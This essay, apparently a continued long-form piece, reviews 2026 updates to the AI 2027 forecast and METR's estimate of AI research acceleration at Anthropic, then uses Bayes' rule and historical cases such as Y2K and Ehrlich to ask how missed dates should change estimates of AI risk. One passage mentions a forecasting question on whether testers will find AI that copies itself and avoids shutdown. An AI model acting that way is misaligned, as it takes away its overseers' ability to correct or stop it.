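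METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models reduced the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because it tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

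Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers the central finding significant but notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier work.

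Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Anthropic had told prospective investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra had not worked on the investigation or seen the redacted parts.

### "In 2027 After All"

Five days after METR published its findings, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that overall progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Crediting AI with 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's figure of 1.9 gives about the same result. In AI 2027, AI does not speed up research that much until five months later, so on this measure real progress was ahead of the scenario.

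All the authors now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They defined this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it earliest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all office work would exist before 2028. They called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

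The forecasters' model had not predicted this. In August, even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. The forecasters looked for the mistake and reported that they could not reach strong conclusions. They still used the model for part of the new forecast, keeping only the simulated histories in which AI reached a speed-up of 1.7 by November. In half of these, a superhuman AI researcher appeared by February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later.

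The February figure deserves little trust, because it comes from the few runs in which nearly everything went unusually fast, and the model had just performed badly. The simpler methods, which extend recent trends, are better evidence. They gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028, and most made no allowance for AI speeding up research further. But they assume that the trends will continue and that METR measured them correctly. An observation this surprising may be wrong, as well as the model. The calculation that reduces 1.9 to 1.7 also reduces METR's all-company figure of 1.4 to about 1.3.

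In February, the authors graded uplift, meaning AI's contribution to research, as the measure furthest behind the scenario, at 17% of the predicted pace, but by November they had it five months ahead. Uplift may really have grown that abruptly, or people's estimates of it may still be too unreliable to rely on so heavily.

### Doubts about the November forecast

Several people who took METR's findings seriously thought METR had drawn too much from them. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely endorsed the findings but argued that they are evidence only about automating AI research. Many people who expect superintelligence late accept that AI will automate AI research, but think that progress in other fields will be slower because it requires data that AI companies do not have. METR did not study that question. Tadepalli also suspected that Anthropic was improving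 its models faster partly because it had more computing power for experiments. METR had ruled out only growth in the computing power used for training.

Tom Davidson, whose simple model the authors had used as one of their methods, agreed that AI research would be automated sooner than he had thought. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) was more cautious about whether progress would then keep accelerating. Doubling the pace without running short of computing power is evidence against the view of economists who expected a shortage to prevent any such gain. But a shortage could still appear later, and he called an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

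Zvi Mowshowitz, who had called METR's results "several months ahead" of the AI 2027 timeline, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little under 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) also complained that many people were making changes they should have made months before. He thought people should prepare both for superintelligence arriving in 2027 and for it not arriving then, because a plan that works in only one of those cases is a bad one.

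*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) distinguishes the direction in which AI is heading from how fast and how far it will go. This distinction is useful for assessing the scenario's record so far. AI companies concentrated on automating their own research, as the scenario predicted, and AI became much better at it. The speed is still in dispute, and the scenario's most extreme events are all still in the future.

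### Updating or evasion

As of December 2026, the scenario has been neither refuted nor confirmed. Marcus was premature in declaring it postponed, and so were the authors in subtitling their November update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The post gives probabilities and reasons for doubt, but a reader who sees only the subtitle will again remember a year and miss the uncertainty. Krishnan made the same complaint about the original title.

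A good forecaster should change a forecast when new evidence arrives, but someone who never wants to be wrong can also keep moving a date. An evasive forecaster usually moves the date later as it approaches, gives no reasons that others could check, and avoids mentioning the old date. AI 2027 has mostly done the opposite. It moved its dates later in 2025, when progress was slower than expected, and earlier in 2026, when progress was faster. It published its reasons, kept its old forecasts online, and scored its predictions before it had to. People who want a pause in AI development have a motive to give early dates, yet in November 2025 Kokotajlo publicly gave a later one, which his critics could use against him.

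Their revisions still have weaknesses. A forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should already have made it. Three moves in the same direction within a year therefore suggest that they were reacting too slowly, as Mowshowitz complained of people generally, though three is too few to be sure. An outcome they had given less than a 4% chance also suggests that their ranges were too narrow. They have changed the milestone twice, from a superhuman coder to an Automated Coder and then to a superhuman AI researcher. They had reasons each time, but the changes make the dates hard for an outsider to compare.

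The November forecast applies only if there is no "substantial deliberate slowdown", and the forecasters are campaigning for one. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, they could attribute that to any pause or new safety rule. To prevent this, they would need to say now how long a delay would count as substantial, and what pace of progress they expect METR to find at Anthropic by the middle of 2027. If progress then fell well short without such a delay, they should trust their forecasting methods less, as well as choose a later year.

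The same standard applies to sceptics. *My AI Predictions for 2027* meets it by making its own predictions that could prove wrong. One is that AI will not allow developers to make a video game of 2025 quality in a single month by July 2027.

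## What a missed date shows about the danger

If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, critics of AI 2027 will probably conclude that it was wrong about the danger as well as the date. Its authors could reply that a delay doesn't remove the danger. Neither answer settles how much less afraid a reasonable person should be. Probability theory offers a way to work that out if the forecaster stated odds beforehand. The example below uses an imaginary forecaster and illustrative numbers.

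### Bayes' rule

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that some dangerous AI capability will exist by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance that it will exist by the end of 2032. In 100 equally likely futures, the capability arrives by the end of 2027 in 20, between 2028 and 2032 in 30, and later or never in 50. If 2027 ends without it, only the last 80 futures are still possible. The capability arrives by the end of 2032 in 30 of those 80, so the forecaster should lower the 2032 figure from 50% to 37.5%.

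This is an application of Bayes' rule, which follows from an essay by the English minister Thomas Bayes, published in 1763:

New probability of a claim = old probability × chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ overall chance of the evidence

Here the claim is that the capability arrives by 2032, with an old probability of 0.50, and the evidence is that it had not arrived by the end of 2027. If the claim is true, that evidence had a 0.60 chance, because the capability arrives after 2027 in 30 of the 50 futures where it arrives by 2032. The overall chance of the evidence was 0.80. The rule gives 0.50 × 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.375, the same answer as crossing out futures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the method as reducing the probability of the excluded possibilities to zero and scaling up the rest by a common factor, so arrival between 2028 and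 2032 remains three-fifths as likely as arrival later or never.

People find this surprisingly hard. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, gave 61 American students problems about looking for a letter or waiting for a late bus. The letter had an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely to hold it. As the search went on without success, the students had to estimate the chance that it was in the desk at all. None of the 61 got a full set of numbers right. Many made one of two mistakes:

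| Empty drawers so far | Correct answer | Never changing the 80% | Taking off 10 points per drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 80% | 70% |
| 4 | 67% | 80% | 40% |
| 7 | 33% | 80% | 10% |

People make both mistakes in the dispute about AI too. Some believers stay equally confident however many dates pass, and some critics treat each missed date as much stronger evidence than it is. Konold also found that some people take a probability of 80% to mean "it will happen". They would see a single miss as proof that the forecast was wrong.

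The more confidence a forecaster put in the early dates, the more a missed date should lower belief that AI will ever be built. Herbert Simon, for example, was very confident in his twenty-year deadline. In the LessWrong discussion *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* (2011), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern applied the desk calculation to AI. Gwern started with a 90% belief that someone would build it eventually, and calculated how much belief should remain if nobody had done so by various years. If the likely dates form a narrow bell curve around 2050 (with a standard deviation of 10 years), only 17% should remain by 2070. With a wider curve (17 years) the figure is 52%, and if every year from 2000 to 2100 is equally likely, the same formula gives 73%. Gwern concluded that a missed date should reduce belief only a little unless the forecaster was very confident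 in the early years.

### Arrival and danger

The risk of disaster is the chance that the capability arrives (*arrival*) multiplied by the chance of disaster if it does (*danger*). If the danger is 10%, the forecaster's original estimate of the risk by 2032 was 50% × 10% = 5%. After the missed date, it is 37.5% × 10% = 3.75%.

The risk by 2032 has fallen by a quarter, so a critic who says that the risk has gone is much further from the truth than a defender who says that nothing has changed, though both are wrong. The reduction is smaller over longer periods. If the forecaster had given a 90% chance of arrival by 2100, the miss would lower it to 87.5%, and the risk by 2100 would fall only from 9% to 8.75%.

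Separating the two numbers can expose mistakes that checking dates would not reveal. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked for Open Philanthropy, once estimated a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by 2070 and a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by then. Together, these figures implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI existed. When he imagined facing billions of machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he realised that he would be much more worried than that, and decided that his 5% had been too low.

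Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, found that some well-informed people also disagree mostly about how dangerous AI is. In spring 2023 they had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, discuss AI risk for eight weeks. At the end, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. Yet the groups almost agreed about when advanced AI would arrive, giving chances of 88% and 90% that by 2100 it would outperform people's thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. A missed date in the 2020s would do very little to settle a dispute like that.

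However, the result depends on which milestone counts as AI's arrival. The researchers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. If this milestone is what matters, much of the dispute is about timing after all. Strong evidence that AI gains power slowly, even after it can do most intellectual work, would then greatly lower the estimated risk for this century.

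### When one outlook produced both numbers

A critic can reasonably object that the 3.75% calculation left the danger at 10%, a figure from a forecaster whose predicted date was wrong. If both estimates came from the same way of thinking about AI, the missed date is a reason to doubt the 10% too.

Bayes' rule can account for this objection. Suppose a listener is undecided between two outlooks and gives each a 50% chance of being right. People with outlook A gave the capability a 60% chance of arriving by the missed date, and people with outlook B gave it 5%. The miss had a 40% chance if A is right and a 95% chance if B is right. The probability of A falls to 0.50 × 0.40 ÷ (0.50 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.95), or about 30%, and the probability of B rises to about 70%.

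Whether the listener should also lower their estimate of the danger depends on how much danger each outlook implies. For simplicity, we assume that people with either outlook expect the capability to arrive eventually.

| Danger under A | Danger under B | Listener's estimate before the miss | After the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 11% | 7.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 20% | 11% | 14.7% |

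The critic's objection, that a missed date is a reason to worry less, works if the people who expected the capability soonest were also the most afraid of it. If they were the least afraid, their mistake should make the listener more worried. Simon was closer to the second case, since he expected capable machines early and did not fear them.

Even in the top row, the critic should ask why the date failed. Any prediction depends on several assumptions, and its failure alone does not show which of them was wrong. Someone who believes that AI will quickly improve itself has reason to expect advanced AI early and also to fear it, because people would have little time to correct mistakes. If the date passes because self-improvement was slow, the estimates for arrival and danger should both fall, but if it passes because of a chip shortage, only the estimate for arrival should. A fear based on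 the difficulty of giving machines the right goals may not depend on the date.

The evidence gives the critic limited support. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that accuracy on short-term questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. Rosenberg and colleagues asked their participants to find questions due by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether testers would find AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between their risk estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Most questions about AI's progress or its effect on the economy mattered less. For these people, then, several years without dangerous behaviour would be better evidence against the danger than a missed date for a capability.

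Tom Davidson used the same kind of reweighting in a report on AGI timelines for Open Philanthropy. He combined several mathematical models of when AGI might arrive, and gave less weight to those that implied it would probably have arrived already. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, but other assumptions he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

A weakness of this method is that the result depends on the starting weights. A listener who began with 90% confidence in outlook A would still have 79% after the miss. Bayes' rule doesn't determine which starting weights to use, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about whether there are any standards for choosing them beyond consistency. Two people can therefore revise their views correctly after the same failed forecast and still disagree widely, but neither can reasonably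 become more confident in outlook A because of it.

### Repeated misses and shared errors

One miss leaves outlook A with a 30% chance of being right. If its supporters make a second forecast with the same odds and miss again, that chance falls to 15%, and a third miss lowers it to 7%. A long run of failures can therefore discredit an outlook even if each failure alone is weak evidence against it.

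Epoch AI's *Grokking semi informative priors*, which explains Davidson's method, counts every year without AGI since 1956 as a failed attempt, for a total of 65 by 2021. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 100, a standard formula puts the chance in the next year at 1 in 165 after 65 failures. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, objected that the earliest attempts at any invention have essentially no chance of complete success. This is a strong objection to counting the early years the same as later ones. The failure to build AGI in the 1960s is good evidence that Simon misjudged the problem, but almost no evidence about whether people can build AGI with the computers of the 2020s.

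The mistakes must also be independent for repeated misses to count separately. If ten forecasters with outlook A reached their 60% independently, from different evidence, and all ten missed, the probability that A is correct would fall from 50% to about 1 in 5,700. If nine of them copied the tenth, there was only one mistake, and the probability should fall only to 30%. Most real groups are somewhere between these two cases.

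AI forecasters influence each other. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, a writer worried about AI is reluctant to publish probabilities, partly because doing so seems to contribute to "information cascades", in which people adopt a view because others hold it, so a few judgements look like many. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The researchers thought this was mainly because participants expected trusted peers to have learned something new. That can be a sensible reason to follow them, but one person's mistake can then spread through the group.

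Members of one circle of friends may share the same mistakes and insights, which weakens a common argument on each side. A critic who lists ten missed dates from that circle may be counting one mistake ten times, and the same problem arises when a defender cites ten of its worried researchers.

### Dates that move after the fact

In the worked example, the forecaster's original median was 2032. After 2027 passes without the capability, the chance that it arrives by 2032 falls to 37.5%, so the median has to move later. Keeping the old date would be a mistake, although critics often treat a later one as an attempt to escape a failed prediction.

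A forecast that always stays twenty years away can be consistent. Someone who thinks the capability has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't arrived already, will always have a median forecast about twenty years ahead. But keeping the 3.4% unchanged through decades of failure would be unreasonable, because each year without success is some evidence that the true figure is lower.

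The better test is whether forecasters lose enough confidence in their method after a miss. If supporters of outlook A had been 90% confident in the missed date instead of 60%, the miss would have cut the probability that A is right from 50% to under 10%, and they could not fairly have kept the same reasoning and changed only the year.

Experts often do something close to that. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* summarizes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasters, which divided them into "foxes", who draw on many ideas, and "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory. When a result surprised them, the foxes changed their estimates by about 59% of the amount Bayes' rule required, and the hedgehogs by 19%. Sometimes the hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction. At those rates, a fox who should have lowered the probability of outlook A from 50% to 30% would stop at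 about 38%, and a hedgehog at about 46%.

Tetlock also found that many experts misremembered the odds they had given, and that experts excused failed predictions by saying only the timing was off. That excuse is sometimes true, and checking it requires odds recorded before the date. Readers can make that check for AI 2027 because Kokotajlo and Lifland published their revisions.

### More time to prepare

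In the worked example, the danger was 10% no matter when the capability arrived. But a later arrival may be safer, because researchers have longer to find safeguards and governments have longer to pass laws. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* took this hopeful view when AI 2027's dates moved later.

Suppose a forecaster gives the capability a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 30% chance of arriving between 2028 and 2032. Suppose also that the danger is 20% if it arrives in the first period and 10% if it arrives in the second. The risk by 2032 is then 20% × 20% plus 30% × 10%, or 7%. If the first period passes without the capability, the chance that it arrives in the second becomes 30% ÷ 80%, or 37.5%, and the risk falls to 37.5% × 10%, or 3.75%. The miss removes nearly half the risk, compared with a quarter if the danger were the same in both periods, because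 it rules out the more dangerous period.

A delay helps only if people use it to prepare, though. It could even make things worse if more companies start competing, or if computing power keeps accumulating so that AI advances very suddenly once someone finds the missing idea. Some evidence suggests that worried experts take preparation into account. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, six of the worried participants lowered their estimates of the risk, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention after GPT-4.

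### Warnings that fail because people listened

A forecast can also be *self-defeating*, meaning it fails because people acted on it. If a city evacuates before a flood, a prediction that thousands will drown should turn out false. The usual example in the debate about AI is the ozone hole, which *Memetic Judo #1* counts as a true warning. People still argue about whether the Y2K computer bug is another example.

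The absence of a disaster is weaker evidence against a warning when people acted to prevent it. Suppose a warning has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, disaster follows 80% of the time when nobody acts and 10% of the time when people do. If it is wrong, there is no disaster either way. By Bayes' rule, when no disaster happens, the chance that the warning was right falls to 17% if nobody acted, but only to 47% if people did.

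In the second case, the absence of disaster is almost no evidence against the warning, but it isn't evidence for it either. Anyone who claims that a warning worked needs other evidence, such as measurements like those of the ozone layer or a comparison with a place where nobody acted. They also have to show that people took the step the warning called for. Companies did not pause after the 2023 open letter, so its supporters cannot credit a pause for the absence of disaster since then. They could credit other safeguards if they can show that those safeguards prevented harm.

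A conditional warning isn't self-defeating in the same way. If companies add the safeguards, the warning has not failed, because nobody has tested it.

Sceptics' forecasts can come true because people acted on warnings, which can also make those warnings look mistaken. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4% estimate for transformative AGI by 2043 includes a 30% chance that regulation would prevent it even if every earlier step on their list succeeded. They expected the odds of regulation to "rise massively" as people saw AGI approaching. They allowed another 10% for delay caused by AI, perhaps because an expensive superintelligence would warn people to slow down. Without those two steps, their estimate would be about 0.6%. If 2043 passes without AGI, they will have been right about the date, but perhaps partly because governments listened to people who were more worried than they were.

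### When "not soon" fails

If the capability does arrive by the end of 2027, the listener who gave each outlook a 50% chance should raise outlook A to 92%. This is a much bigger change than the fall to 30% after a miss, because B's supporters had been so confident that the capability would not arrive by then. If A's supporters put the danger at 20% and B's at 2%, the listener's estimate of the danger rises from 11% to 18.6%.

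The original forecaster, who put the danger at 10% if AI arrives, should raise the risk from 5% to 10% only because arrival is now certain. Before the outcome was known, the estimate had a 20% chance of rising to 10% and an 80% chance of falling to 3.75%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 5%, which matches the original estimate. A forecaster who expects a different average should change the estimate without waiting for the outcome.

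In the 2022 tournament, experts thought AI was almost four times as likely to win Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 as superforecasters did. After AI won the gold, someone who had trusted the two groups equally on the pace of AI should have favoured the experts' view by about four to one. But sceptics deserve the same defence as the people who warn of disaster. Being wrong about the date of a mathematics medal does not show that the superforecasters were wrong about extinction, unless the same reasoning led them to both conclusions.

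Forecasters who fear AI have also given dates that were too late. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors, estimated how much computing power AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain and with evolution. Davidson's 2023 update, which allowed for AI that speeds up AI research, moved the median forecast for AGI from 2053 to 2043. Scott Alexander writes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that even 2043 now feels "on the late side". A miss of this kind is a reason to raise estimates of the risk in the coming years, but it doesn't show that Cotra exaggerated or understated how dangerous AI is.

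Carlsmith uses a river to explain how much more worried a sceptic should become as AI advances. A boater thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10% chance that the waterfall, if there is one, is big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile along will say so. If the boater reaches that point and sees no sign, the risk rises to 10%. The boater should have expected this rise, since seeing no sign was the most likely outcome. In the same way, a sceptic who thinks AGI is likely but probably safe can expect to worry slightly more as it gets closer. A jump from 8% to 50% would need surprising news about the waterfall's size.

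As Carlsmith points out, nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about one in five million. Anyone who accepts that estimate has to be at least 99.99% sure that they will never see evidence that would raise it above 0.2%. Few people who dismiss the risk are likely to be that sure about what they will learn.

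The same limit applies to people who are almost certain of disaster. Someone who puts the chance at 99.99% must think there is less than a 1% chance that any future evidence will lower their estimate to 99%.

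## Lists, analogies and other forms of the argument

Few people in this dispute calculate how far a missed date should change anyone's mind. Instead, critics of the warnings usually list failed predictions, compare a warning to a famous false alarm, accuse forecasters of moving their dates, call them a doomsday cult, question their motives, or treat several predictions as one. Each of these arguments is sometimes fair, and people who warn about AI use all of them too.

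### Lists of failures

*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world, mostly based on religion. Thelot argues that warnings about AI follow the same pattern as religious prophecy: "The prophesied apocalypse is no different than the ones of yesteryears." The essay concludes that the warnings are more interesting as a sign of old anxieties than as a guide to policy.

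The length of a list of false warnings doesn't show how often warnings are false, because the list leaves out the ones that were right. If the 200 false warnings on a list came from a total of 201, a new warning deserves strong doubt, but if they came from a total of 400, a new one has an even chance of being right.

People who list failed warnings about technology rarely look for the warnings that proved right. In a 2023 debate, Yann LeCun cited past opposition to writing, the printing press and trains. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that critics like LeCun and Marc Andreessen choose only technologies that turned out to be safe. People who warned that airships were a dangerous way to carry passengers were right, so airlines don't use them, and such lists leave out their warning. This is a good reason to distrust the lists, but a complete count might still show that people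 exaggerated most of the dangers of new technology.

A complete count would also have to include true warnings that people ignored. In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead from car exhausts would slowly poison the public. The next year a US government committee found no good grounds for a ban, and American drivers could still buy leaded petrol in the early 1990s. Researchers had strong evidence by 1950 that smoking causes lung cancer, but cigarette companies disputed it for decades. Neither warning would appear on a list of dates for the apocalypse, because neither gave a date or predicted an apocalypse. They are imperfect precedents for AI, because doctors could examine people whom lead or tobacco had already harmed, and there are not yet any victims of superintelligence to examine.

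The result of counting past warnings that came true depends on the reference class. Warnings about AI look very weak beside religious prophecies of the end of the world, and much stronger beside scientists' warnings about industrial poisons. Someone choosing a class should look for features that affect how likely a warning is to be true, such as whether experts on the subject share it and whether anyone has evidence of how the harm would happen. They should choose before counting, so that they can't pick the class that gives the answer they want. A list made this way, including both hits and misses, would be legitimate evidence about the odds that a warning is true.

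Some people who warn about AI are no more careful. In a 2023 survey of sceptical arguments, Vemir Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy write that using the past to support scepticism about AI's future "stands on shaky ground". They then argue from the past themselves. They point out that people a generation ago would have thought many of today's AI systems impossible, but they don't count the things people thought impossible that still are.

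### Was Y2K a false alarm?

Some warnings are hard to judge even decades later. Many computers stored years as two digits and might read 2000 as 1900. Some programmers knew about this "Y2K bug" by the 1980s, but governments gave it little attention until the second half of the 1990s. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts the worldwide cost of preparing for it at around $300 billion, and other estimates reach $500 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Sceptics can therefore list Y2K as a false alarm, and defenders as a disaster that people prevented.

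The Y2K bug was real, and tests found it before 2000. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes a 1997 test at a Chrysler factory, where staff set the clocks to the last day of 1999. The security system shut down and would not let anyone in or out. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 10% used dates and 4% of those, roughly three controllers, had faults. Kraft considered all its controllers critical because a fault could leave food undercooked. Martyn Thomas had led Deloitte's international Y2K consulting work, so he had a professional interest in the view that the problem was serious, but these tests are good evidence that some systems needed repair.

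The economist John Quiggin, who had called the Y2K problem overstated in 1999, thinks most of the money spent on it was wasted. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he compares countries that prepared thoroughly with those that did not. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and concentrated on critical systems, but the country had no serious failures. Small businesses that had done nothing also had few problems. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, so about twice as many should have followed in 2000. Quiggin argues that since nobody had reported a critical failure in 1999, the best estimate for 2000 was zero.

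The Conversation replies that suppliers had sent corrected software all over the world, which protected people who did nothing themselves. Quiggin had already answered a similar argument. He said it doesn't fit the official account, in which engineers had to check huge numbers of individual devices, and that if waiting for other countries' repairs was enough, Australia could have waited too.

Quiggin recommended fixing most systems only after they failed. An aluminium plant's experience gives evidence for and against this approach. Thomas reports that the plant's control software couldn't handle the 366th day of 1996, a leap year, and that the resulting shutdown damaged equipment. Quiggin had assumed that such faults were too minor to report, but this one was serious. However, a sister plant in Tasmania heard about the failure in time to override the software by hand, so learning from the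 first failure worked there.

Some of the best evidence comes from a forecast made before 1 January 2000, which could not have been adjusted to fit the outcome. In *The Millennium Bug*, Ross Anderson (1999) reported on 11 December the findings of a check of systems across more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges at Cambridge University. ERP Today's *Did software wolves cry BUG in Y2K?* quotes the conclusion that the university would not have been much worse off "had we done nothing at all".

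A fair list would treat Y2K as two predictions. Engineers who said that some unrepaired systems would fail were right. People who predicted the collapse of power, banking and transport would probably have been wrong even if the world had prepared much less, because places that prepared little had hardly any trouble.

### Why nobody can record a correct extinction forecast

Lists of failed extinction forecasts are biased because nobody would be alive to record a correct one. Suppose people on each of 1,000 planets hear one warning of extinction. If the warning is true on 100 planets, everyone there dies, and historians on the other 900 all find that their planet's warning was false. Historians would find the same thing if the warning were false on all 1,000 planets.

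Philosophers disagree about whether the historians can also treat their own survival as evidence. If they can, surviving one warning that had a 10% chance of being true favours the safer possibility by only 10 to 9. Surviving ten such warnings would favour it by almost 3 to 1, so a long history of survival could still be somewhat reassuring.

The bias weakens one argument against extinction forecasts, but it is not evidence that any of them is true. It weakens that argument equally whether the forecast comes from an astronomer who has measured a comet's path or a prophet who dreamed about one. Only evidence about the particular danger can distinguish the two. The bias also can't explain why forecasts of smaller disasters failed, because people have survived every famine and pandemic so far and could have recorded any correct warnings.

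### Coffee and the atom

In 2024 Scott Alexander replied to a social media thread that compared fear of AI to old fears about coffee. He took the argument to be that coffee proved safe despite those fears, so AI will too. He first objected that people have also worried about things that did happen, and that the thread gave no reason to think AI was more like coffee than like those things.

He then considered two more charitable readings. The argument might mean that most technologies turn out well, but people also argue this way from overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. Or it might mean that the world has never ended, but those fears were mostly about many people dying, which has happened. Neither reading explained the choice of coffee as an example.

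Alexander asked whether he ever made the same mistake, and found an example he had liked. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had taken this as a useful warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible. He now admitted that it had the same weakness as the coffee argument, because it showed only that one supposedly impossible thing was possible.

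He considered three ways to rescue both arguments:

- One example can refute a claim of complete certainty. But few people are completely certain about AI, and the existence of one lottery winner doesn't mean that anyone else should expect to win.
- An example can remind people of many similar cases. But the coffee argument then requires evidence that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and Russell's requires evidence that experts who call something impossible are usually wrong. Alexander thought that nobody had made such a count and that it might not be possible.
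- An example can be one small piece of evidence among many. But its value depends on how the speaker found it. An example picked at random would tell us a little, while one picked because it suits the speaker tells us almost nothing.

He ended by saying he still didn't understand why people found the coffee argument convincing. He added that even the coffee example was doubtful, since some rulers had feared coffee houses would breed revolution, and revolutionaries did organize in them.

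Alexander was right to treat the two arguments alike, but he was a little too hard on both. People do say that so many worried experts must be onto something, or that a leading scientist would know if a thing were possible, and a single counterexample is a fair answer to either claim. An analogy is also legitimate when the two cases share whatever decided the outcome, but coffee and AI don't seem to.

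### Paul Ehrlich and the moving date

A Pessimists Archive article republished by Human Progress (2023) makes a more serious comparison, predicting that "history will prove Yudkowsky just as wrong as Ehrlich". Paul Ehrlich opened his 1968 book *The Population Bomb* with the claim that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". World population has since more than doubled, and farming has become productive enough to feed most of the extra people.

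Ehrlich's defenders can't easily claim that his warning prevented the disaster he predicted. Better crops did much to prevent it, and farmers in India and Pakistan were already planting new kinds of wheat when his book came out. Ehrlich had written that the battle to feed humanity was lost, so the success of those crops is evidence against him. The article also attributes China's one-child policy and forced sterilization in India to fear of overpopulation. Ehrlich was one of many people who spread that fear, but the example shows how much harm governments can do when they act on a mistaken warning.

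The comparison is weaker as evidence about AI. Ehrlich and Eliezer Yudkowsky share great confidence and a gloomy tone, and both persuaded many educated people, which is a reason to check Yudkowsky's reasoning carefully. But Ehrlich was wrong because he underestimated how much food people could grow, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on any similar assumption. The article's better objections are about AI itself. For example, it argues that a computer can practise chess against itself millions of times because the rules are fixed, and that the real world is not like that.

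The same article accuses both men of refusing to admit error. It reports that Ehrlich, at 90, still thought he had been wrong only about the dates, and predicts that Yudkowsky will still be "shouting 'the end is nigh'" after decades of being wrong. It quotes a fair question from Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, who asked how many years the world has to go without ending before such people consider that their reasons were wrong.

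This charge is fair when a date has passed and the forecaster gives a new one with the same confidence and no new reason. Yudkowsky's 2001 guess that AI would take off between 2005 and 2020 failed, so critics can reasonably ask what he learned from it. His later remarks give them weaker evidence. The article quotes him as saying that a child conceived in 2022 had "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. Such a child would start kindergarten around 2028, and he didn't say what probability "a fair chance" meant.

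People who expect rapid progress make a similar complaint about sceptics. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy object to "continued doubt in our progress towards generality, every step of the way", and cite the view that machines won at chess by brute force rather than general thinking. Sceptics who hold this view have changed their test if they once said that only a generally intelligent machine could win at chess, but not if they never said so.

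### Doomsday cults

The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* reports that LeCun called people who predict an AI apocalypse "apocalyptic cults". He worried that they made others feel helpless, which could be true whether or not AI is dangerous. Thelot treats the warning's resemblance to prophecy as a reason to discount it. In Thelot's outline, a prophet warns a corrupt world of disaster, people suffer, humanity comes close to destruction, something saves it, and a perfect age begins. Thelot gives the example of scientists who divert an approaching asteroid at the last moment, but a real asteroid would fit the outline as well as an imaginary one, so the fit is not evidence that a danger is imaginary.

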